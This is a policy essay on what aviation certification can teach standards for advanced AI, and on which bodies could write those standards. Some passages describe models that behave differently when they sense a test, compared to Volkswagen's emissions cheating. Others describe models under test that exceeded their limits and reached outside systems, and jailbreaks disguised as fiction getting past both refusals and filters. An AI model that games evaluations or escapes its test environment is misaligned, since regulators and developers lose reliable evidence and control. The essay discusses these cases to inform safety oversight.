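Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, ten times better than the target. Showing that this type of pump is reliable enough takes only about 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 pumps on test benches could complete in about four months. Engineers work through the aircraft this way, tracing which combinations of component failures could cause each catastrophe.

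Manufacturers can multiply the probabilities of separate failures only if the failures are independent. A burst tyre might damage two pumps at once, or a mechanic might install both wrongly. Manufacturers therefore search each zone of the aircraft for causes that could disable several parts together. If they can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the whole set as a single failure.

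A backup copy doesn't protect against faults in software. A program doesn't wear out, so its faults are there from the beginning, and a second copy fails on exactly the same input as the first. Engineers have tried asking separate teams to write different versions. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their faults were independent, perhaps because programmers tend to find the same things difficult.

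Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded in 1993 that no practical amount of testing could show that software was reliable enough for such uses. If a program fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait about 114 years to see one failure. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. When they extended the trend in one program's failures, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

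Regulators therefore approve complex flight software largely on the evidence of how a company developed it. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests run, since untested code might do something nobody asked for. The process is strictest at level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

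None of this proves that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli thought nobody had a feasible way to prove it. The FAA defends its overall approach by pointing out that aircraft have been acceptably safe in service. That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on a safety record that took decades of flying to build.

### Whether a trained model can follow either route

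DO-178C fits a trained model badly, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written requirements. The model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and engineers can't identify which weights carry out a given requirement. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't help either, because every part of a neural network runs on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

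Aviation regulators have responded by keeping trained models away from anything that could cause a crash. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components at the two most critical levels, A and B. It also rules out safety-related systems that keep learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The FAA has agreed on how Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, can show that a small neural network meets the agency's rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore.

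The first edition of ED-324, an international standard for machine learning in aircraft, will cover only the less critical levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group writing it, still lists it as a draft due on 31 December. Developers of advanced AI already make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but the group plans its separate analysis of this method for mid-2027. EASA (2026) included reinforcement learning sooner, in draft guidance published in June.

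Despite its experience, aviation has no agreed way to certify a trained model for a job where failure would be catastrophic. This should lower expectations of how much assurance an AI certificate can provide. Aviation's stopgap of giving the model only minor jobs is also mostly unavailable to developers of advanced AI, because they sell general-purpose models and don't know in advance how customers will use them.

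Parts of the process are still useful. A developer can document its training data, freeze the version it tests, confirm that the version on sale behaves the same way, and reassess the model after every change. The FAA has complained that the draft aviation standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. That complaint seems right for advanced AI, because developers often can't predict a model's abilities from how they trained it.

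Redundancy also carries over to AI, but in a weaker form. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a separate filter to block harmful answers. Suppose each lets through 1 dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes were independent, only 1 in 10,000 would get past both. But the same requests, such as those disguised as fiction, might get past both, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. The combined rate could then be close to 1 in 100. Auditors should therefore apply the FAA's rule and count the two as one safeguard until the developer shows that they fail independently. A very different control, such as a DNA supplier's screening of orders for dangerous sequences, is less likely to fail for the same reasons.

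Models are easier than aircraft to test at scale, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a flight system. Three billion test conversations would be expensive but feasible. However, they would prove less than they seem to, because the formula assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that somebody can tell whether each answer was harmful. It also matters that the failure rate is measured per conversation. If people held a billion conversations a day with the model, a failure that occurred once in a billion conversations would happen about once a day.

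### Who bears the loss

An airline that has a crash loses its aircraft, crew and passengers, and often future customers' confidence. The passengers Teo describes refuse to board an unsafe aircraft because they would be the ones killed. But a company that uses a model to write software has no such reason to worry about a stranger who uses the same model to design a pathogen.

Customer pressure will therefore be weaker for AI's most serious risks than it is in aviation. Insurers can't fully replace it, because they cap what they pay for extreme losses. Teo's argument is stronger for everyday failures, such as a model that gives a bank's customers wrong information, because the bank will want to avoid those itself.

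Control of market access is more promising, since a government can act for people who aren't customers. But it protects a country less than it does in aviation. When the EU bans an unsafe airline, its aircraft can no longer crash in Europe. A country that bans an unsafe model can still suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that starts wherever the model remains available. The developer still loses sales, but the ban protects the country well only if most other countries also ban the model.

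### The same flaw in every copy

Most air crashes are independent events. A storm that brings down one aircraft does not make a crash on another continent more likely. Design faults are the main exception. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed less than five months apart after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down, and regulators grounded the type worldwide.

Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, so this exception is the normal case for AI. Problems can also spread much faster than in aviation, because someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can post it online and thousands of people can use it the same day.

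When aircraft of one type share a fault, regulators can order all of them fixed or grounded. This remedy may work even better for some AI models. Mechanics need time to reach every aircraft, but a developer can withdraw or replace a model within hours if customers use it through the developer's own computers. The remedy fails if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies that people run on their own machines, so any check on a dangerous model has to come before publication.

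Learning from accidents also works less well for AI. A typical air crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can use what they learn to prevent the next one. An epidemic engineered with AI would be an unacceptable way to find out which safeguards work. Aviation's practice of collecting near-miss reports would be more useful to AI developers than learning from accidents, provided that they share the reports with one another and with regulators.

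### People who want the system to fail

The FAA's analysis of system failures takes account of gusts, lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires, but its definition of an outside event excludes sabotage. This is sensible because an average failure rate is a poor guide when someone is trying to cause the failure. A flaw that appears in one in a billion ordinary conversations with an AI system may hardly matter, but an attacker who has found the words that trigger it can produce it every time.

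Aviation handles sabotage mainly through security rules, such as those for screening passengers, that are separate from its safety rules. A standard for advanced AI can't separate safety from security so neatly, because misuse accounts for so much of the danger. It has to cover theft of the weights and who may use the riskiest abilities. It can also borrow a method from airport security, where inspectors test checkpoints by trying to carry dummy weapons through them. Adversarial testing of a model works in much the same way. In both cases, a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not get through with the time and tools they had.

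### Models that may recognise a test

A wing bends in a laboratory much as it does in flight, but an AI model might behave differently in a test if its training has made it sensitive to signs that it is being tested. Some models have produced remarks during evaluations that the situation looked like a test. Such behavior could badly mislead a regulator, as it did when Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The cars passed for years. Training could unintentionally produce a similar habit in a model, and its developer might sincerely report good results.

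More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even three billion hours of testing without a failure provide very little evidence of how it behaves with customers.

The most useful aviation tool for advanced AI is surveillance in service. Airlines record data from ordinary flights, and ramp inspectors examine aircraft that have just carried paying passengers. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) recommended asking how a company would detect misuse and unexpected behaviour after an AI system enters service. An auditor could compare the system's test results with a sample of real use. Customers' privacy would need protection, which is a bigger problem with private conversations than with records of an aircraft's speed.

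### No agreed measure of risk

Aviation regulators can count accidents and flight hours, and they broadly agree on what both mean. No comparable measures exist for the worst risks of advanced AI. To estimate the chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic, an analyst has to guess how many people would try, how much the model would add to what they could learn elsewhere, and how many would succeed in the laboratory. No one has data on any of these comparable to the failure records of a pump.

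Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the one-in-a-billion target as an example of what other industries do, but call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". They want companies to state how much risk they would accept, to give their decisions a principled basis. For the decisions themselves, they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra safeguards, because abilities are easier to test than risks. They also warn that a numerical limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

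AI standards can use aviation's severity scale without the probabilities attached to it. A standard can demand much stronger evidence that a system won't help with pathogens than that it won't give rude answers, even if nobody can say how often either will happen.

### Harm before release

Regulators certify an airliner before it carries paying passengers. Prototypes fly earlier, but with test pilots and under special permission. The FAA's rule on system failures doesn't apply while an aircraft is in storage or in the workshop, where a fault endangers few people.

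An AI model can do damage before its developer decides whether to sell it. According to Lee, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed between July and September 2026 that models under test had exceeded their limits and reached outside computer systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. All these incidents were much smaller than the catastrophes that safety standards are meant to prevent, but they happened at three leading companies within months, so they are hard to blame on one careless laboratory.

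A certificate required only at release would have come too late to prevent them. The permit for a test flight is a better precedent than the certificate for an airliner. Before a test, a regulator or auditor would check the test environment, including what the AI model could connect to, who was monitoring it and how they would stop it. The same conditions should apply to models that a company uses only internally, since these could reach outside systems without being sold.

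### Aviation was also immature once

Supporters of the comparison can reply that regulators knew very little when aviation's rules began. States signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, about two decades before the British regulator set numerical limits on failures for Concorde. The FAA adopted such limits in 1982, and ICAO did not begin its systematic audits until 1999. Early regulators relied on simpler principles, such as the rule that no single fault should cause a disaster.

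This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for reliable estimates of AI risk before writing any rules. But AI rules may be harder to keep up to date once written. Aviation's rules improved over decades, partly because of crashes, and an aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a lesson learned early protects many later flights. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so evidence about last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, and a standard that takes two years to write may describe tests that are no longer adequate for the newest models.

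Another reply is that AI has few leading developers. Koessler and colleagues think that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. Inspectors could examine each of these decisions in detail, which nobody could do for every flight. This may be the biggest practical advantage AI regulators have over aviation regulators. With so few suppliers, however, a government will hesitate to shut one out. The advantage may also fade as abilities that only the leaders have today become cheaper for others to reproduce.

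ICAO's audits of governments could be applied to AI with fewer changes than most of aviation's technical methods. An auditor can check a government's laws, staff and enforcement without knowing a model's failure rate. Such an audit would not show that the government's technical judgements were correct, so its usefulness would depend on progress in testing models.

The table sorts aviation's main tools by how well they suit advanced AI.

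| Aviation tool | Does it transfer? | Use in a standard for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| International audits of national authorities | Yes | Check each government's laws, staff and enforcement |
| Stricter rules for worse outcomes | Yes | Demand the most evidence about the gravest dangers |
| Reassessment after a change | Yes | Repeat the relevant tests when a developer updates a model |
| Reports of near misses | Yes | Include incidents during testing and internal use |
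| Redundancy | With changes | Count several safeguards as one until the developer shows that they fail independently |
| Approval of the development process | With changes | Add direct tests of the finished model |
| Approval before service | With changes | Begin before risky tests and internal use |
| Surveillance in service | With changes | Compare test results with real use, while protecting privacy |
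| Grounding every aircraft of a type | With changes | Withdraw hosted models; check before a developer publishes weights |
| Refusing market access | With changes | Coordinate with other countries, since a ban in one gives limited protection |
| A numerical limit on catastrophic failures per hour | No | Use capability thresholds until risk estimates improve |
| Safety analysis that leaves out sabotage | No | Treat misuse as a central part of safety |
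| Customers who demand safety to protect themselves | No, for harm to outsiders | Use penalties and liability to make developers take account of outsiders |
| Learning from fatal accidents | No, for the gravest risks | Act on near misses and test results |

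## Choosing who writes the standard

Nearly every country accepts ICAO as the writer of international aviation standards. No organisation has that role for advanced AI, and five kinds of body could plausibly fill it.

| Candidate | Who decides | Time to write a standard | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international standards committee for AI | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Up to 3 years; 9 months at the fastest | Both take part |
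| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee for AI | European standards bodies, with larger countries' votes counting for more | More than 3 years for the first AI Act standard | Neither has a vote |
| Government AI institutes and their international network | Each government for itself | Months for guidance | The United States takes part, China does not |
| An industry body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Untested, probably months | Three American companies are planning it |
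| A treaty body like ICAO | A council of elected states | About 2 years, once the treaty is in force | Depends on who ratifies |

The candidates also differ in expertise, independence from the companies that would have to comply, and legitimacy, meaning how far outsiders accept their right to make the rules. Most of the arguments are about these three qualities.

### Using the standards bodies that already exist

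Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that existing standards bodies could help govern AI development, namely ISO, its sister organisation the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. These bodies had long experience of getting experts from rival countries to agree on a text, and governments, buyers and trade rules already gave their voluntary standards some force. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, for example, countries generally have to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. Cihon thought a specialised body like ICAO might well suit AI, but preferred institutions that people could start using at once.

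Cihon's best evidence was ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. By 2017, companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Companies will evidently pay a lot to follow a voluntary standard if regulators or customers reward them for it. Cihon admitted that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems, and expected AI standards to be a partial solution too.

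Cihon also predicted that standards for safety in basic research would be the hardest to get. Companies write compatibility standards without encouragement because they gain when their products work together, but they have much less reason to write standards for research safety, which customers don't see. The prediction has held up well. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, and iTeh's catalogue page, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, later listed 45. But Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and on AI in general, not on the safety of the most capable models.

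In 2019 the leading AI laboratories were largely missing from this work, and Cihon urged them to join. Cihon also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many technology companies, become a liaison organisation, which can read a committee's drafts and contribute but can't vote. It has since done so, and ISO also lists the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks, as liaisons. The laboratories have meanwhile put much of their effort into their own standards body.

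SC 42's great advantage is its membership. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed China, Russia and the United States as participating members at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. ISO sends each finished draft to all its full members, who have three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

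In December 2020 SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers, according to an archived ISO page. If all 47 had voted on a draft, it would have needed 21 approvals from participating members, and 12 rejections from members and observers combined would have stopped it. So no single country can block a draft, not even the United States, whose national body runs the committee's secretariat, but a large enough group of allies could.

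The main weakness of ISO's process is that it is slow. According to Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides, a new ISO standard can take 36 months, or nine on the shortest path. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start earlier. A developer of advanced AI may release several generations of models in that time. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, so a small company or a researcher in a poor country has to pay to read the requirements.

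Fort rates a globally inclusive process like SC 42's high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, but the low one for expertise is plausible. The people who know how to test the newest models mostly work for a few companies and government institutes, and an expert who spends three years on a committee has less time to test models.

### Europe's late standards

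When a law depends on such a committee, late standards can put the law's timetable at risk. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the standards weren't ready. EN 18286, the first standard that companies could use to show compliance with the Act, came more than 14 months after the April deadline.

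Lawmakers caused some of the delay by asking for standards about a year before they had finished the law. JTC 21 also couldn't copy ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, because a company can apply it mainly to risks to its own business, while the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. Europe therefore has its own management standard, and a multinational company may need to satisfy both. ICC had warned in 2025 that AI standards, as well as laws, were starting to diverge in this way.

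JTC 21 would be an odd choice to write standards for the whole world, since only European bodies vote on its standards. But once the Commission lists one of them, companies that want to sell in Europe have a commercial reason to follow it, wherever they are based. SC 42's standards have no legal effect unless a government adopts them.

### Government institutes

Unlike SC 42, national institutes have staff who test the newest models themselves. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The British institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general method of defeating its safeguards and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

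Government bodies can also write quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, produced a risk guide for generative AI in about nine months, from October 2023 to July 2024. The guide didn't need an international vote, but companies didn't have to follow it.

The institutes depend on AI companies for access to models and on politicians for nearly everything else. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), point out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. An institute that criticises a company too harshly might not get access to its next model. In 2025 both the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, which suggests how quickly a new minister can change the priorities. Gadinis adds that a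 Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left every US federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the President.

The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes nine national governments and the European Union. They can't all have equal influence over a test that one of them designed, but they can at least check that it works in more than one laboratory, which is roughly the network's job. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya are members, but China is not. Fort expects a group of like-minded governments to be fast and expert, but to have low legitimacy with everyone it leaves out.

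### How FINRA makes brokers obey

American AI companies have taken as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

FINRA has power because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. If FINRA suspects a firm of selling pensioners unsuitable investments, its investigators can demand the firm's records, and a firm that refuses risks suspension. A hearing panel then decides the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

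The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that expulsion may shut a firm out of the securities industry altogether. F in the compliance condition then includes all the firm's lost future profit. The duty to hand over records also raises p, because FINRA doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower.

The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them, and American courts may insist on this kind of control. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that FINRA, a private body with the power to close a business, was probably using government power without enough government supervision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same problem.

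An AI version would also need a supervisor. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to give powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). But the SEC's expertise is in markets, not in pathogens or hacking, and Congress would probably have to pass a law before another agency could do the job.

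### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry authority

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to be enough to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

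The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model from any country that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards.

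Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, far more often than ISO updates its standards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

The proposal was popular with other technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC, and that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop the plan.

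The plan then stalled. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together.

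On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors.

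The working group had discussed well-known people for the top posts, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, though it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. It also hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted CAISI had enough resources.

SAFA has FINRA's structure but lacks the law that makes FINRA powerful. No developer has to join, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) found that SAFA's enforcement powers remained undefined. A member that dislikes a decision could leave and keep selling its models. F would then be close to zero, and SAFA would have to rely on whatever customers and insurers were willing to pay for its approval. Without a government supervisor, SAFA would also have trouble coordinating the slowdown that Hassabis suggested,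 because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

Congress might make AI safety standards legally binding, but not necessarily SAFA's. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one passed, SAFA could supply the regulator's technical standards, or the regulator might write its own.

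### Whether companies can write their own rules

The obvious danger is capture, in which a body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To guard against capture, FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this safeguard can weaken over time as the public members acquire their own conflicts of interest.

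A few insiders can capture a standard without rewriting it, by influencing how it is interpreted. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety switch also sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the boiler code. The executive helped draft an inquiry to the society about the kind of switch a small rival, Hydrolevel, had just introduced, and the society's reply implied that it was unsafe. Sales staff at the executive's company showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

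*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which proposes a supervised self-regulatory body, contains the best reply to this objection. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and such a body would replace some of that with a formal process in which the government and outsiders had a defined role. It could also pay market wages, which a government agency usually can't. Both points are fair, but the first holds only if a supervisor makes the process public. FINRA has to send its rules to the SEC, whereas SAFA as planned would answer to nobody outside the industry.

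Nguyen and colleagues would have only neutral funders pay for the text that defines "safe" and "tested", while companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This looks affordable, because writing a standard mostly takes salaries and meetings, while running the tests takes expensive computing. A company could still try to influence the test designers, but it couldn't threaten to cut their budget.

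Rivals worry more about being shut out. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Gomez agreed AI needed guardrails but asked "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". This is a good question, although Cohere competes with these companies and so has its own interests.

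A testing requirement that costs $5 million would hardly trouble Google, but it could put a start-up with $20 million in the bank out of business. Hassabis addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, which protects most small companies. But if the body keeps raising its thresholds as the best models improve, a model that needed testing last year may be exempt this year, even though it would be just as useful to someone making a pathogen.

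Developers who publish their models' weights have a different complaint. The companies planning SAFA mainly sell access to models that run on computers they control. They could easily accept a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but a developer who has published the weights can't comply. Safety is a good reason to require strict checks before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, but such a rule would also help the companies writing it, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which reason had mattered more. An independent writer could adopt the same rule without being suspected of self-interest.

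### Secrets and foreign governments

Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and the article gives national security more attention than most proposals do. A body that received every leading model before release would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Some of its findings, such as a reliable way to use a model to attack power stations, would be too dangerous to publish.

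This affects who can write the tests. ISO could publish a rule that developers must test whether their models help with pathogens, but it shouldn't publish the questions, because anyone can buy an ISO standard. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and the US National Laboratories in these tests. A purely private SAFA would find it harder to get classified information about what attackers can already do.

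The more secret the tests are, however, the less reason foreign governments have to trust them. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to resist having an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. They also think the public will distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A standard that also covered these issues might win over more of the public, but it would take longer to write and be harder to test.

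Supporters can reply that a standard doesn't have to stay with the people who wrote it. Cihon suggested developing some AI standards independently and then transferring them to an international body under its existing procedures. Foreign governments could then examine and change the text before voting on it. They would be much less likely to accept the original authors as permanent judges of who had complied.

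### Separating the board from the companies

Accounting shows how an industry club can become more independent. Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, describes how professional accounting bodies set up an international standards committee in London in 1973. The SEC later refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the founders separated the board from the industry that funded it. Board members became full-time, gave up their jobs with accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control.

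Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no say in the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use them. The United States doesn't, and has a similar board of its own.

Gadinis wants AI companies to copy this arrangement instead of asking for an agency that the President could control. It addresses the capture objection much better than SAFA's current plan does, and other countries would find it easier to accept a board that several governments help to oversee. The SEC had something the club wanted, although it didn't write the new constitution itself. Governments could use the same kind of leverage by refusing to give SAFA's standards any legal effect until its board was independent.

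The weakness of this model is that the accountants' club took 28 years to change, and its standards spread because governments had the power to require them. AI companies could copy the 2001 structure from the start, but they would have to give up control before they knew what the standard would require.

### What governments have signed

AI executives generally want American rules to become international. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found in July that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. In September OpenAI asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI systems, and on 23 September Altman called for national and international standards before the UN Security Council. At home, the US government has so far preferred the voluntary company commitments in the White House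 Accord.

Other governments have started without it. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with the Norwegian prime minister's name at the top of the list. The president of the European Commission signed, as did leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. (Some reports counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

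They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

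The signatories didn't promise to do any of this by a particular date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the signatories the next day. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China.

Britain, France and Japan did sign the next text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists them among the nine countries that signed on 9 November, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google, Meta and Nvidia did not.

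The Paris signatories went into more detail. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with shared technical standards, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. All the signatories committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, though they left open whether this would need a new mechanism for cooperation.

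They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities had "established or recognized". The declaration doesn't specify who should write those standards, so France could recognise a European standard and Japan one from ISO, and both would be keeping their promise. Countries can sign the declaration easily and would find it hard to break because it sets no deadlines or penalties.

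Twenty-four countries signed at least one of the two texts, and five signed both. This is a respectable start for a coalition, whose members could agree to buy only from developers that met a common standard. But the United States and China signed neither. Company signatures only partly fill the gap, since Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris but no Chinese developer did. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in signing ten broader principles, but these are much too general to audit as requirements.

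### Waiting for an AI version of ICAO

A treaty body would have the strongest claim to legitimacy, because governments would have agreed to its powers in advance. ICAO is also faster than ISO, typically taking two years to produce a standard rather than three.

Creating the body takes longer. The Chicago Convention entered into force in April 1947, more than two years after states signed it, and ICAO adopted its first standards a year later. That was fast for diplomacy, and it happened at the end of a war with the United States leading the effort. An AI treaty would probably need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, and China would have to accept inspectors or some substitute for them. Supporters of an International AI Organization have proposals for this, but governments can use a standard somebody else has written without waiting for such an organization.

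A treaty body might also lack the right experts. ICAO can call on aviation authorities that have certified aircraft for decades. Only a few governments can test advanced AI, so most members would vote on methods they couldn't check themselves.

### Dividing the work

No candidate is fast, expert and independent while also having both the United States and China as members. Giving one candidate the whole job would be a mistake, because different parts of a safety standard require writers with different strengths.

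The tests need experts, secrecy and frequent revision, so the institutes' network is the best available body to write them. Industry should pay for equipment and comment on drafts, but not vote. Engineers can say what a model is able to do, but elected governments should set the risk thresholds, because these depend on how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits.

SC 42 could write the parts of the standard that change slowly, such as common definitions and rules for what records developers must keep and how they report incidents. China has a vote there, and these requirements don't reveal how to build anything dangerous. Fort similarly suggests that the United States and China agree on plans for responding to incidents, while a smaller group of governments with similar values sets safety thresholds.

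An ISO standard could require developers to run the network's current tests, because ISO's drafting rules let a standard refer to another document without giving a date, in which case the latest edition applies. The institutes could then replace a test that is no longer useful in weeks, without asking 47 national bodies to vote again. China might object to having its obligations changed by a network it doesn't belong to. The network could meet that objection by inviting Chinese specialists to help with the tests that reveal the least, such as those for how reliably a model follows instructions, and by letting each government run the sensitive tests in its own laboratories.

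## Writing requirements that can be checked and revised

Standards writers must turn duties such as "test models for dangerous capabilities" into clauses that an outsider can check. Cyber capability is a good example because testers can let a model attack a simulated company network without hurting anyone, while the same kind of test with a real pathogen would be too dangerous to run.

AI companies already have definitions of dangerous cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the company's highest level, "Critical". A model reaches it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. This definition is far more precise than "dangerous", but an auditor would need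 more detail to apply it, because "many" might mean five systems or five hundred, and experts could disagree about whether a given network is hardened.

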